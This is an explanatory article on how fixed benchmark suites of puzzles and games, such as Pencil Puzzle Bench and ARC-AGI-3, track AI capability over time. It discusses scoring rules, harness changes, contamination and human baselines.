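# Using fixed public task suites to track AI capability growth over time

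## Fixed task suites and why they are rerun on new models

A fixed task suite, which most of the literature calls a benchmark, is a set of problems that stays the same while successive AI models attempt it. The problems may be exam questions, programming tasks, logic puzzles or small video games. Because the problems do not change, people attribute changes in the score to changes in the models. AI companies quote suite scores when they release a model, and independent groups run the suites themselves. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs a collection of them with consistent, documented settings.

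A single score is hard to interpret. If a model solves 40% of a set of puzzles, the model may be weak or the puzzles may be hard. Running the same puzzles on a second model allows a comparison, and a few years of scores show a trend. Extending the trend takes little extra work, because the makers only have to rerun problems they have already written. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) gives this as the reason to treat a suite as infrastructure rather than as a project. Scores can rise quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 repair jobs from open-source Python projects, language models went from 40% to above 80% in one year, according to Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

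Developers tend not to keep these series going. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 suites. Once a company's models did well on a suite, the company used it less often in later announcements or dropped it. Outsiders therefore have a good reason to keep rerunning old suites.

### Models, agents and harnesses

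Task suites are usually used to test a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and that answers written requests with text. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out long working before it answers. The first came out in September 2024, and many have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much working they do. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, and models don't hold that status for long. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was a frontier model in March 2026, and by September the company had GPT-6 Astra.

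A language model only turns input into output. To play a game or repair a program, it needs software that shows it the current state, carries out its chosen moves, keeps its notes and gives it tools. This software is called a harness, though some authors call it a scaffold. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, receiving the result of each one. Anthropic points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

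The human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a suite of 135 short games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, while frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The 100% therefore means that some people can finish each game, not that a typical person can finish them all.

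### The three parts of a suite

A suite consists of items, a scoring rule and a test procedure. An item is one problem, such as a puzzle, game, level or question. The scoring rule turns a model's answers or moves into a number. The test procedure covers all other test conditions, such as the wording of the request, the tools, the number of attempts, the compute limit and the harness. All three parts have to stay fixed for scores from different years to be comparable, but many definitions include only the first two. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), for instance, defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a metric.

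*An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) asks for a bounded dataset, with no additions or later curation unless the makers specify them, so that everyone works toward the same target. In practice, some evaluations omit tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems on two of its models because of trouble with the testing infrastructure. Omitting those 23 problems, 4.6% of the suite, could shift a score by a few points if they were hard.

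The scoring rule can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a person finishes a level of a game in 10 moves and a model finishes it in 100. The model scores 100% if the rule counts finished levels, but 10% if the rule divides the person's moves by the model's. ARC-AGI-3 squares that ratio to penalise blind trial and error, so the model scores 1%. Because the same play can produce such different scores, a trend line that switched from one rule to another would not show how capability had changed.

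The test procedure is the easiest part to change without noticing, as happened in American school testing. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils, and it says its long-term trend programme has used substantially the same tests for decades, which lets it chart reading since 1971. Estimated reading proficiency appeared to fall steeply between 1984 and 1986, and officials declined to report the 1986 results. Zwick (1992) attributes part of the drop to changes in the order and context of questions reused from 1984. According to Education Week (1990), the investigators concluded that the measure should stay the same when measuring change.

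AI testing had a similar accident in September 2026, when news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the harness that produced Sol's 7.8%. That is still a large rise, but the change of harness accounted for about 37 of the 92 points in the headline gap, or 40%.

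*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) writes a benchmark score as S(F; B, Π, T, C), a notation that is not specific to images. F is the system under test; B is the benchmark's construction, including its items and scoring metric; Π is the evaluation protocol; T is prior tuning and selection; and C is the resources allowed. Π, T and C are all part of the test procedure, broadly defined. A published score that omits any of these three may look comparable with another when it isn't. Such omissions are common enough that the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

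### Public, semi-private and private items

Makers of suites also have to decide who may see the items. Anyone can download a public set. The makers use a semi-private set only to test models through a company's interface, so the items pass through that company's computers. Almost nobody outside the makers sees a private set. ARC-AGI-3 has all three, with 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

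Public items let anyone check a result or look for faults in the suite. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line jobs, which found a task that asked for a script without saying where to save it, even though the automatic check looked in one particular place. An agent could follow the instructions and still fail. Outside researchers also often have access only to the public items. *Schema* (2026), which presents a new kind of game-playing agent, reports results on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games because the foundation does not release the other 110 for general academic use.

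Making items public can inflate scores, because anyone can train on them or build a harness around them. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Public items can also end up in a model's training data without the developer intending it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-ceiling scores on the same 25 games, but warns that two of the models it used were released after the games became public and may have been trained on them. A suite is saturated when scores are so near the top that it no longer separates the best models, and the paper claims saturation only for the public set.

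Semi-private sets are a compromise. ARC Prize requires the companies it tests to agree not to retain data, but it still expects some leakage over time, so it releases a new version of its suite about once a year. Each company also has general rules on customer data, and these rules change. Bonifacic (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers can now keep their prompts and responses on their own servers. Fully private testing is safer but narrower, and everyone else has to trust the tester. In July 2026, NIST started a private testing programme in which volunteers submit models to be tested on data that the developers never see. According to NIST (2026), it opened with three tests and results from one model.

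A tester who has both public and non-public items can compare a program's scores on them. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports such a comparison from 2024, using the ARC Prize Foundation's first suite. A program that had won an earlier competition scored 39% on public items and 17% on semi-private ones, while a newer entry scored 42% and 43%. The first program's gap mixes overfitting, in which a program fits the known items too closely, with a difference in difficulty, since the foundation's testing policy says the public items in that suite were easier. For ARC-AGI-3, it is unclear whether the public games are easier or harder than the non-public ones. The foundation's April paper calls them materially easier than the private games, but its current policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones.

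### Why puzzles and games

Puzzles and games are only some of the suites in use, but they suit this method unusually well. The main examples here are Pencil Puzzle Bench, which draws logic puzzles from public collections, and the ARC-AGI series.

The biggest attraction is that a short program can check the result, such as whether a filled grid obeys the rules or a game has reached its winning state. Anthropic lists the merits of checking by code as speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility. A research report is harder to check because experts may disagree about whether it is thorough, and a second language model, which often does the marking, may mark the same report differently on another day.

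Makers can also adjust the difficulty without changing the kind of problem. A logic puzzle can have a larger grid, and a game can have later levels that combine ideas from earlier ones. The first two ARC-AGI suites both use coloured grids with a hidden rule, but an average item takes people about 30 seconds in the first and about 300 seconds in the second.

Members of the public can attempt most of these items, which makes a human baseline affordable. The ARC-AGI-3 games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", so a model cannot score well just by having read more than the human players. François Chollet, who created the series, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so a test of it has to exclude prior knowledge as far as possible.

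### What a rising score can mean

If the best model solves 20 of the 100 logic puzzles in a suite one year, and a newer model solves 80 the next, chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise. Assuming the puzzles are a random draw from many of their kind, each score has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard error of about 5.7 points, and the 60-point rise is more than ten times that.

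It is harder to say how much of the rise from 20% to 80% reflects growth in general capability, the ability to do well on a wide range of tasks, including ones that nobody prepared the model for. People who quote such scores usually want to know about this ability. But an accuracy figure can describe two narrower things, which NIST distinguishes in its report AI 800-3. One is performance on exactly these items, and the other is performance on the wider population of similar items. There are at least five possible explanations for the rise.

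- The newer model may be more able across the board, for example at keeping track of many constraints at once. Its scores should then rise on other suites too. Deveci and Ataman did find that scores on suites of the same reasoning type tend to rise together, but also that a new and harder suite of that type often brings them down again.
- It may have become good at these puzzles and at little else. Automatic checking helps here as well: a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass the check, over and over. This is targeted training, and it needs none of the actual test items. The foundation believes that something like it happened to the first two ARC-AGI suites, whether or not anyone intended it.
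- The answers may have leaked into the training data, which is called contamination. The older model failed 80 puzzles. Memorised answers to 60 of those would produce the whole rise, with no gain in skill at all.
- The newer model may have used more computing per puzzle, through longer working or repeated tries. Imagine a model with a 20% chance on every puzzle at each try. If the tester allows seven independent tries and counts any success, its expected score is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. (Real puzzles differ in difficulty, so the gain would be smaller.)
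- The harness may have improved. In July 2026 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported just what its title describes, with no change to the model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. One reading is that a poor harness hides ability that the model already has. But a harness can also contain its designers' own solution: with a handcrafted one, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another.

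Several of these explanations can be true together, and for most suites nobody knows how much each contributes. Deveci and Ataman make this point about ability and contamination. Keeping the harness fixed rules out a better harness as the cause of the rise, private items make leaked answers unlikely, and capping compute controls for longer reasoning and repeated attempts. None of these precautions distinguishes a broadly better model from one that is only better at logic puzzles, because both would score 80%.

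## Building and scoring a suite from public puzzle collections

In a pencil puzzle, the player fills in cells, shades them or draws lines on a grid until it satisfies a fixed set of rules. Sudoku is the best-known kind. Enthusiasts post these puzzles online, so the maker of a task suite can start from a large existing stock. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026), released in March 2026, takes its puzzles from puzz.link, a Japanese community that gathers them from blogs, Twitter and competitions.

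### From 62,231 puzzles to 300

The collection holds 62,231 puzzles of 94 kinds. Waugh ran each one through a solver, a program that translates the rules and clues into logical conditions and searches for a grid that meets them all. The solver had to confirm that the puzzle has exactly one solution. One standard way to do this is to find a solution, forbid it and search again. If the second search finds nothing, the first solution is the only one.

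Unique solutions matter most when a suite compares answers with a stored solution. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) reports this problem in Maze-Hard, a suite of shortest-path tasks. Many of the mazes have several shortest paths, but the suite stores only one for each. A small neural network scored 83.8% when its answers had to match the stored paths and 90.8% when any shortest path counted.

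Waugh chose 300 puzzles for the suite, 15 from each of the 20 most common kinds. Within each kind, five need the fewest moves, five come from the middle fifth and five need the most. The puzzles vary widely in size, but they are not a random sample, so a score of 27% on the 300 does not estimate what the model would score on all 62,231.

The suite has no private set. Waugh considers leaked answers unlikely because the community shares puzzles for others to solve and regards posting solutions as bad manners. That argument was reasonable for models trained before March 2026. But according to Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), the full download includes a move-by-move solution with every puzzle, so the argument is much weaker for later models.

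### One puzzle, from prompt to verdict

Light Up is one of the 20 kinds of puzzle. The player places lights in the white cells of a black-and-white grid. A light shines along its row and column until a black cell blocks it. Every white cell must be lit, no light may shine on another, and a black cell with a number must have exactly that many lights directly beside it.

A typical puzzle in the suite has 100 cells, but a toy version can be a 3×3 grid whose middle cell is black and carries a 4. The lights must go directly above, below, left and right of the middle. The black cell keeps opposite lights from shining on each other, and together the four lights reach every corner.

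The model receives a short instruction that begins "Solve the puzzle!!", then the puzzle's name, its rules, a solved example with its moves, and notes on coordinates. The board comes last, as plain text that encodes the cells, borders and clues. The model must reply with a machine-readable list of moves, each a string such as `mouse,left,3,5`, which means a left click at column 3, row 5. For the toy puzzle, a correct reply is a list of four clicks.

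The harness then opens a fresh copy of the puzzle, replays the clicks and checks the result with the same rules engine that puzz.link uses. The engine has a separate list of rules for each kind of puzzle, and an item counts as solved only if every rule holds. A solution with three of four lights correct scores zero. A model that works out the right grid but gets the click coordinates wrong also scores zero, so the score partly measures whether the model can use the interface.

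In a second test mode, which Waugh calls agentic, the model can make moves one at a time, ask for a check, reset the board or give up. A check returns the rule a move has broken and the cells involved. If the model replies in words before finishing, the harness sends back "Not done yet, keep going!!" An attempt can run to 5,000 moves. The median attempt took 29 turns and 17 minutes, and the slowest lasted 14.3 hours.

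The instructions for this mode include a warning that the number of steps affects the grade, but the published score counts only solved puzzles, so trial and error doesn't lower a model's score. Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026) shows a recording in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves one puzzle after 214 tool calls and 62 resets. The model earned full credit, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 rule, which penalises extra moves, would have given it very little.

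### The first results and the counts behind them

Waugh tested 51 models from 11 providers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has the most complete series, because it ran at five levels of reasoning effort.

| GPT-5.2 reasoning effort | Solved in one attempt | Solved with repeated checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 of 300 (0.33%) | 0 of 30 |
| Low | 7 of 300 (2.3%) | 3 of 30 (10.0%) |
| Medium | 28 of 300 (9.3%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) |
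| High | 62 of 300 (20.7%) | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
| Maximum | 81 of 300 (27.0%) | 47 of 84 (56.0%) |

The paper's headline result is an 81-fold improvement from more reasoning, from 1 puzzle solved to 81. Solving one more puzzle at the low end would have halved that ratio, so the increase of 80 puzzles is a more reliable measure. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved 82 in one attempt, slightly more than GPT-5.2. Among older models, OpenAI's o1 solved 2 and GPT-4o solved none.

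The right-hand column needs more careful reading because its last row uses a different set of puzzles. Agentic runs are expensive, so most models attempted only 30 puzzles, from four kinds. The three strongest models attempted 84, which included the original 30 and covered all 20 kinds. On the same 84 puzzles in both modes, GPT-5.2 at maximum effort solved 17 in one attempt and 47 with repeated checking. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking gained much less, going from 24 to 28. But without extended thinking, the same Claude model went from 1 of 300 in one attempt to 9 of 30 with checking.

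Of the 300 puzzles, 49% were not solved by any model in either mode. The best model solved only a third of the 15 Sudoku puzzles. Waugh ran each test once and didn't measure a human baseline, so the results rank the models but don't show how they compare with a hobbyist.

The results also cast doubt on the suite's division into short, medium and long puzzles. The number of required moves explains only about 9% of the variation in solve rates, and the kind of puzzle explains 24%. The solution's compression ratio explains 38.5%. Waugh calculated this ratio by writing out the solution's moves as text, compressing the text with a standard program and dividing the compressed size by the original size. The proposed explanation is that a model can extend a repetitive solution, which compresses well, from partial progress, while an irregular one requires a new decision at each step.

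That explanation is plausible, but I would treat it as provisional. The paper associates repetitive solutions with high ratios, although by its own definition they should have low ones. Length and compression also overlap as predictors, because a longer list has more repetition for the program to compress. Either way, a suite maker who wants easy, medium and hard items can't select them by counting moves.

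### Later scores, and a very small network

In March 2026 the top score was 56.0%. A third-party mirror of the leaderboard shows GPT-5.5 at 83.3% in May and Claude Fable 5 at 97.6% by November. These are most likely agentic scores on the 84-puzzle set, because 70 out of 84 is 83.3% and 82 out of 84 is 97.6%, while no whole number of puzzles out of 30, 60 or 300 gives 97.6%. If so, the comparable GPT-5.2 score is 56.0%, not 27.0%, and the best result rose from 47 solved puzzles to 82 in about eight months, leaving two unsolved in that mode.

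Some of the rise may reflect more reliable service. Of the 37 puzzles that GPT-5.2 failed to solve, 29 ended in a timeout or another technical error, and only 8 ended with the model answering wrongly or giving up. It solved 47 of the 55 attempts it completed, or 85%. The unfinished attempts were probably on harder puzzles, so its true solve rate lies somewhere between 85% and the 56.0% it scores when they count as failures.

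High scores on these puzzles also do not require a general-purpose model. Sghaier and colleagues trained a network with only 7 million parameters, which revises its answer repeatedly, on puzzles from the same collection but outside the suite's 300. They ran it 100 times in parallel with random noise added, then used the network's own estimate of correctness to pick one answer. On 49 of the suite's puzzles, of five kinds and a fixed grid size, this method scored 91.2%, compared with 62.6% for a single run without noise. The best language model scored 34.7% on the same 49 in one attempt. Seven language models pooled together scored 55.1%, counting a puzzle as solved if any model solved it in either mode.

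A larger network that trained on the same puzzles but answered in one pass scored 2.0%, so training data alone does not explain the winning network's result. But the winning network can only fill in grids of the kinds it trained on, so a system can score 91% on part of this suite without any general capability. It is unclear whether the language models' later gains came from similar practice, because their makers do not publish their training data.

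A large public collection can also supply extra test items when the official ones are too few. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) compares two such networks on 61 of the 300 puzzles, where the standard error of one evaluation is about 6 points. The newer network led by 6.9 points, which would be weak evidence on its own. The paper therefore also tests both networks on 393 other puzzles from the collection, where the standard error is about 2 points, and the newer network led by 7.6 points.

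### Items from a generator

Existing puzzles are limited in number, and their authors didn't write them to a difficulty scale. A program that generates puzzles helps with both problems. Simon Tatham's Portable Puzzle Collection is a set of 40 small puzzle games that create new instances on demand. *PUZZLES* (Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2024) turned all 40 into a suite for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

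Size and difficulty can vary separately. In Sudoku, for example, an easy instance requires only spotting cells that have one possible value, while a hard one on a grid of the same size may require following chains of linked cells. Because new instances take almost no effort to produce, Estermann and colleagues could test each trained program on 1,000 random instances of a puzzle, compared with 15 puzzles per kind in Pencil Puzzle Bench. However, a small change in settings can make a puzzle much harder. DreamerV3, one of their two strongest learning programs, solved every instance of the game Netslide on a 2×3 grid but only 22.4% on a 3×3 grid.

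Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used the same software to build a suite for language models. They took 21 of the puzzles, set four difficulty levels and generated five instances of each puzzle at each level, or 105 per level. Every model received the same instances, so the suite is fixed even though a generator produced it. GPT-5, an older model than GPT-5.2, solved 83.8% at the trivial level, 69.5% at the level they call easy for humans, 58.1% at normal and 5.7% (6 of 105) at hard. Three open models solved at most one hard instance each, and one of them, Kimi K2, wrote about three times as much text as GPT-5 at that level.

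Levels like these show where a model starts to fail, which can't be seen from a single average. GPT-5 averages 54.3% across the four levels, but that number depends on how many items the makers placed at each level. Without the hard level, the same model would have averaged 70.5%. Generated suites also have a weakness, because anyone with the same software can produce unlimited practice material.

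### When the answer is a word or a phrase

A rules engine can check a grid, but many puzzles have a word or phrase as their answer. The simplest way to score these is to compare the reply with a stored answer. Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *PhD Knowledge Not Required* with 594 weekly challenges from the Sunday Puzzle, a segment on the American radio network NPR. They first added the missing context to questions that depended on the broadcast date or assumed that the listener was in the United States. They also cut explanations from the stored answers and dropped challenges with many valid answers.

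A reply passes if it contains every phrase in the stored answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. This rule is easy to apply and repeatable, but it can be too lenient or too strict. A reply that lists several guesses can pass if one of them is right. One challenge asks for a US city that, spelled out with its state, has 13 letters, all different. The stored answer lists four places, so a model that found a fifth would apparently get no credit. Under this rule, OpenAI's o1 led with 61% in early 2025.

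EnigmaEval also uses string matching, but its puzzles are much harder. They come from puzzle hunts, events whose long puzzles often mix text and pictures and leave the player to work out what to do. Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* explains that people transcribed every puzzle into a standard layout so that testers can tell a failure to read the document from a failure to solve the puzzle. On its leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 has 39.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 37.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36.8%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the order of these three means little.

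The suite has shrunk slightly, from the 1,184 puzzles Epoch AI gives for the original to 1,161 in the version Scale Labs opened to the public in July 2026. Dropping 23 puzzles can change a score near 39% by little more than a percentage point, which is tolerable here but would matter in a comparison as close as the one at the top.

### Using a model as the judge

String matching fails when a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) has this problem with its riddles, ciphers, wordplay and mathematics, which come from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where the person posting a puzzle normally knows the solution and marks the correct reply as accepted. The researchers started with 30,526 questions and removed those that moderators had closed or that had no accepted answer, leaving 23,777. One researcher who knows the site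 estimates that about 99% of accepted answers are correct and about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer.

Scoring has two steps. A program first checks for an exact match after standardizing punctuation, number words and similar details. If there is no match, a language model reads the puzzle, the stored answer and the reply, and decides whether the answers are equivalent. The model is not allowed to give credit for a reply that hedges between several answers, and a puzzle with several parts counts as correct only if every part is right. Exact matching alone would have caught only 45% to 60% of the answers eventually counted as correct.

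The main results, from autumn 2026, cover 255 text-only puzzles and nine models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 66.1% and the older Claude Opus 4.8 62.9%, with Claude Haiku 4.5 last at 28.3%. Sharma and colleagues then rescored every reply with two other strong judges. No model's score differed by more than 1.6 points across the three judges, and no judge noticeably favoured models from its own company. Weak judges did much worse, with one small model 14 points more lenient than the main judge and another 8 points stricter.

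The stored answers mattered more than the choice among strong judges. People on this site hide solutions in spoiler blocks, and the first version of the suite stored only the first block of each answer. In about 10% of answers with several blocks, the first was only a step toward the solution. In one cipher puzzle, it identified the code, and the answer, TRON, came three blocks later. Sharma and colleagues replaced the first blocks with answers that a language model had extracted from the full accepted replies. A person reviewed 50 of these extracted answers and confirmed 46. The change lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 68.9% to 66.1%. The judge had been accepting partial answers to puzzles with several parts when its reference answer was only a fragment.

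Using a model as the judge creates another problem for a series that runs over years, because the company behind the model may withdraw it. Sharma and colleagues published every reply and verdict, so a later tester can rescore the old replies with a new judge and keep the series consistent, which would be impossible with only the percentages.

All nine models failed the same 17 puzzles. This count covers only the 193 puzzles on which every model returned an answer, so the number among all 255 could be higher. Puzzles that hide a message in their own presentation are common among the 17, but only three are riddles, even though the 193 include 75 riddles. The list could also change if the models were run again. When Sharma and colleagues reran two models on more than 200 puzzles with identical prompts, the totals moved by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles switched from right to wrong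 and a similar number from wrong to right.

### Unfinished attempts and partial credit

A suite also needs a rule for attempts that end in a timeout or a technical error. Waugh counts them as failures, while Sharma and colleagues leave them out of the percentage. The table applies both rules to two models from each suite. The counts for Puzzling-Bench follow from its published percentages.

| Suite and model | Solved | Wrong | Unfinished | Score if unfinished attempts fail | Score if they are left out |
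| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pencil Puzzle Bench, GPT-5.2, maximum effort, one attempt | 81 | 87 | 132 | 27.0% | 48.2% |
| Pencil Puzzle Bench, Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking, one attempt | 82 | 207 | 11 | 27.3% | 28.4% |
| Puzzling-Bench, Kimi K3 | 139 | 90 | 26 | 54.5% | 60.7% |
| Puzzling-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 153 | 102 | 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The choice of rule can change the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are level under one rule, but GPT-5.2 is 20 points ahead under the other. Kimi K3 is either just above GPT-5.6 Sol or more than 5 points below it, depending on the rule.

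Leaving out timed-out attempts inflates the scores of slow models, because they tend to time out on the puzzles they find hardest. Sharma and colleagues confirmed this by rerunning some of the missing attempts, which lowered Kimi K3 from 65.0% to 62.9% and Grok 4.7 from 55.0% to 50.6% under the earlier stored answers. Counting missing attempts as failures makes scores too low, because it penalizes models for limits in the company's servers. Neither rule is clearly right, so the best practice is to publish all three counts, as both suites do.

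None of these suites gives partial credit in its main score. Pencil Puzzle Bench could, because its engine can count broken rules at every step, but Waugh proposes that count as a training signal rather than a score. All-or-nothing scoring strongly affects the shape of a trend. The median puzzle among the 300 takes 54 moves. A model that gets each move right 95% of the time, independently, and never corrects a mistake would solve 0.95⁵⁴ of such puzzles, or about 6%. At 99% per move, it would solve 58%. A 4-point gain in per-move accuracy would therefore raise the whole-puzzle score by 52 points.

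## Building and scoring a suite of games

In a game, the player acts, sees the result and acts again, and some information appears only after a move. A pencil puzzle, by contrast, comes with its rules and shows the whole board from the start. If nobody explains a game's rules, the player has to learn them by playing, so a suite of such games can test how quickly a system learns something new. Games are harder to score than puzzles because two players can both win, one in 20 moves and the other in 2,000.

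### Atari games and the human-normalised score

Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment in 2013. It connects a program to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The program receives the screen image and the score, and sends back joystick moves. Bellemare's group wanted a single learning method that could handle dozens of games. Their first version covered 55 games, and researchers later settled on a standard set of 57.

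Points in one game mean nothing in another, so an average of raw scores would be useless. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind rescaled each game using two reference scores, one from random joystick moves and one from a professional games tester:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

On the normalised scale, random play gets 0% and the human tester gets 100%. In Breakout, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DeepMind's program, DQN, 401.2. DQN's normalised score is therefore 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. DQN earned none, the same as random play, so it scored 0%.

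The mean of those two scores is 664%, for a program that can't play one of the games at all. Many researchers therefore prefer the median over games, but the median can miss large improvements. If a program scores 0%, 20%, 90%, 110% and 1,300% on five games, its mean is 304% and its median is 90%. If a new version raises the two worst scores to 80% and 85%, the median is still 90%, even though the program has learned two games it could hardly play before.

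A program can have higher average scores than another and still beat the human baseline on fewer games. DeepMind's MuZero has a mean human-normalized score of about 5,700% and a median of about 2,400%, compared with about 4,800% and 1,900% for DeepMind's Agent57. But MuZero beat the human baseline on only 51 of the 57 games, while Agent57 became the first program to beat it on all 57 in 2020.

Agent57 trained on each game separately, and the slowest one took nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The tester in the 2015 study had practised each game for about two hours. Agent57's result is good evidence that one learning method can master all 57 games with enough practice. It is not evidence of how well the program would play a game it has never played, because the human-normalised score measures skill after training and does not account for how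 long the training took.

### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

ARC-AGI-3, a suite of 135 games that ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, measures how efficiently a player learns an unfamiliar game. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the games were handmade by human designers and give players no instructions, rules or stated goals.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours. ARC Prize documents the controls: four direction keys, a fifth key whose effect differs from game to game, an undo key, and a click on any of the 4,096 cells. Most games use only some of these. The player is told which controls are available, but not what they do or which cells respond to a click. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so a model is not disadvantaged by thinking for a long time. The standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how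 to reply.

*OPINE-World* (2026), which presents an agent for these games, includes a simplified example from a game called ls20. When the agent presses the fourth direction key, its piece moves one cell to the right, but next to a wall the same key does nothing. The agent can then propose the rule that this key moves the piece right unless something blocks the way, and test it on later moves. It also has to guess the goal. For example, it might guess that the piece must stand at an unlocked door, and it keeps this guess only if it fits the moments when the game has signalled success.

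Every game has at least six levels, and the 25 public games have 183 between them. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. In the public game tu93, for example, the player must first get through a maze, then deal with guards, and then with moving patrols. The designers avoided games that only make one idea bigger.

They also wanted each game to differ from the others. As a practical test, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This matters more for a suite of games than for a set of Sudoku grids, because learning the rules of one game should not help a player with the next.

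### Tests with random play

A player might also finish a level by luck. To test for this, the makers ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, and required that the programs beat no level after the tutorial.

They also mapped each level as a network, where each point is a state of the game and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. A program can use this map to estimate the probability that a random player reaches a winning state. This probability could be no higher than 1 in 10,000, except in tutorials, which can be easier. On the first level of ls20, it is 1 in 355.

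The foundation had good reason to worry about blind search. In summer 2025 it held a preview competition with three public games and three hidden ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner scored 12.58% with a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the picture. The runner-up scored 6.71% by mapping the states it had seen. Both programs searched for a win by trying as many actions as they could, without necessarily understanding the game.

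### Tests with people

The makers tested 414 candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Each person came for 90 minutes and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

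If fewer than two of about ten players finished a game, the designers watched recordings to find where people got stuck, then revised or dropped the game.

The published counts for the 25 public games show that people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, although the announcement summarises the outcome as "Humans score 100%". In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. All ten players completed r11l, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35 and 2 of 12 completed sp80. These rates may be slightly high, because the makers discarded attempts of 30 actions or fewer and excluded people who rushed through games with little effort.

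None of this makes the games unfair to AI, because a suite can reasonably test whether a model can do what some untrained people can do in a few minutes.

### The scoring formula

The foundation calls its scoring rule Relative Human Action Efficiency. It adapted the rule from a robot navigation measure that rewards reaching the target by a short path. The rule works in three steps.

The first step scores each level. The human baseline is the upper-median number of actions among first-time players who completed that level. If four people completed it, the third-best count is the baseline, and if five did, it is again the third-best. The level score is

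level score = min(1.15, (human actions / AI actions)²)

and an unfinished level scores zero. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason or use tools for as long as it likes between moves. Restarting a level does count as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* notes.

The second step takes a weighted average over the levels of each game. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, because the early levels are easy and a player may pass them by chance. The third step takes a plain average over all games.

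Real games have at least six levels, but this example uses five to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose a model solves the first three levels, taking twice as many actions as the human baseline on levels 1 and 3 and the same number on level 2.

| Level | Human actions ÷ AI actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
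| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Not solved | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Not solved | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 3 |

The game score is 3/15, or 20%, although the model finished 60% of the levels.

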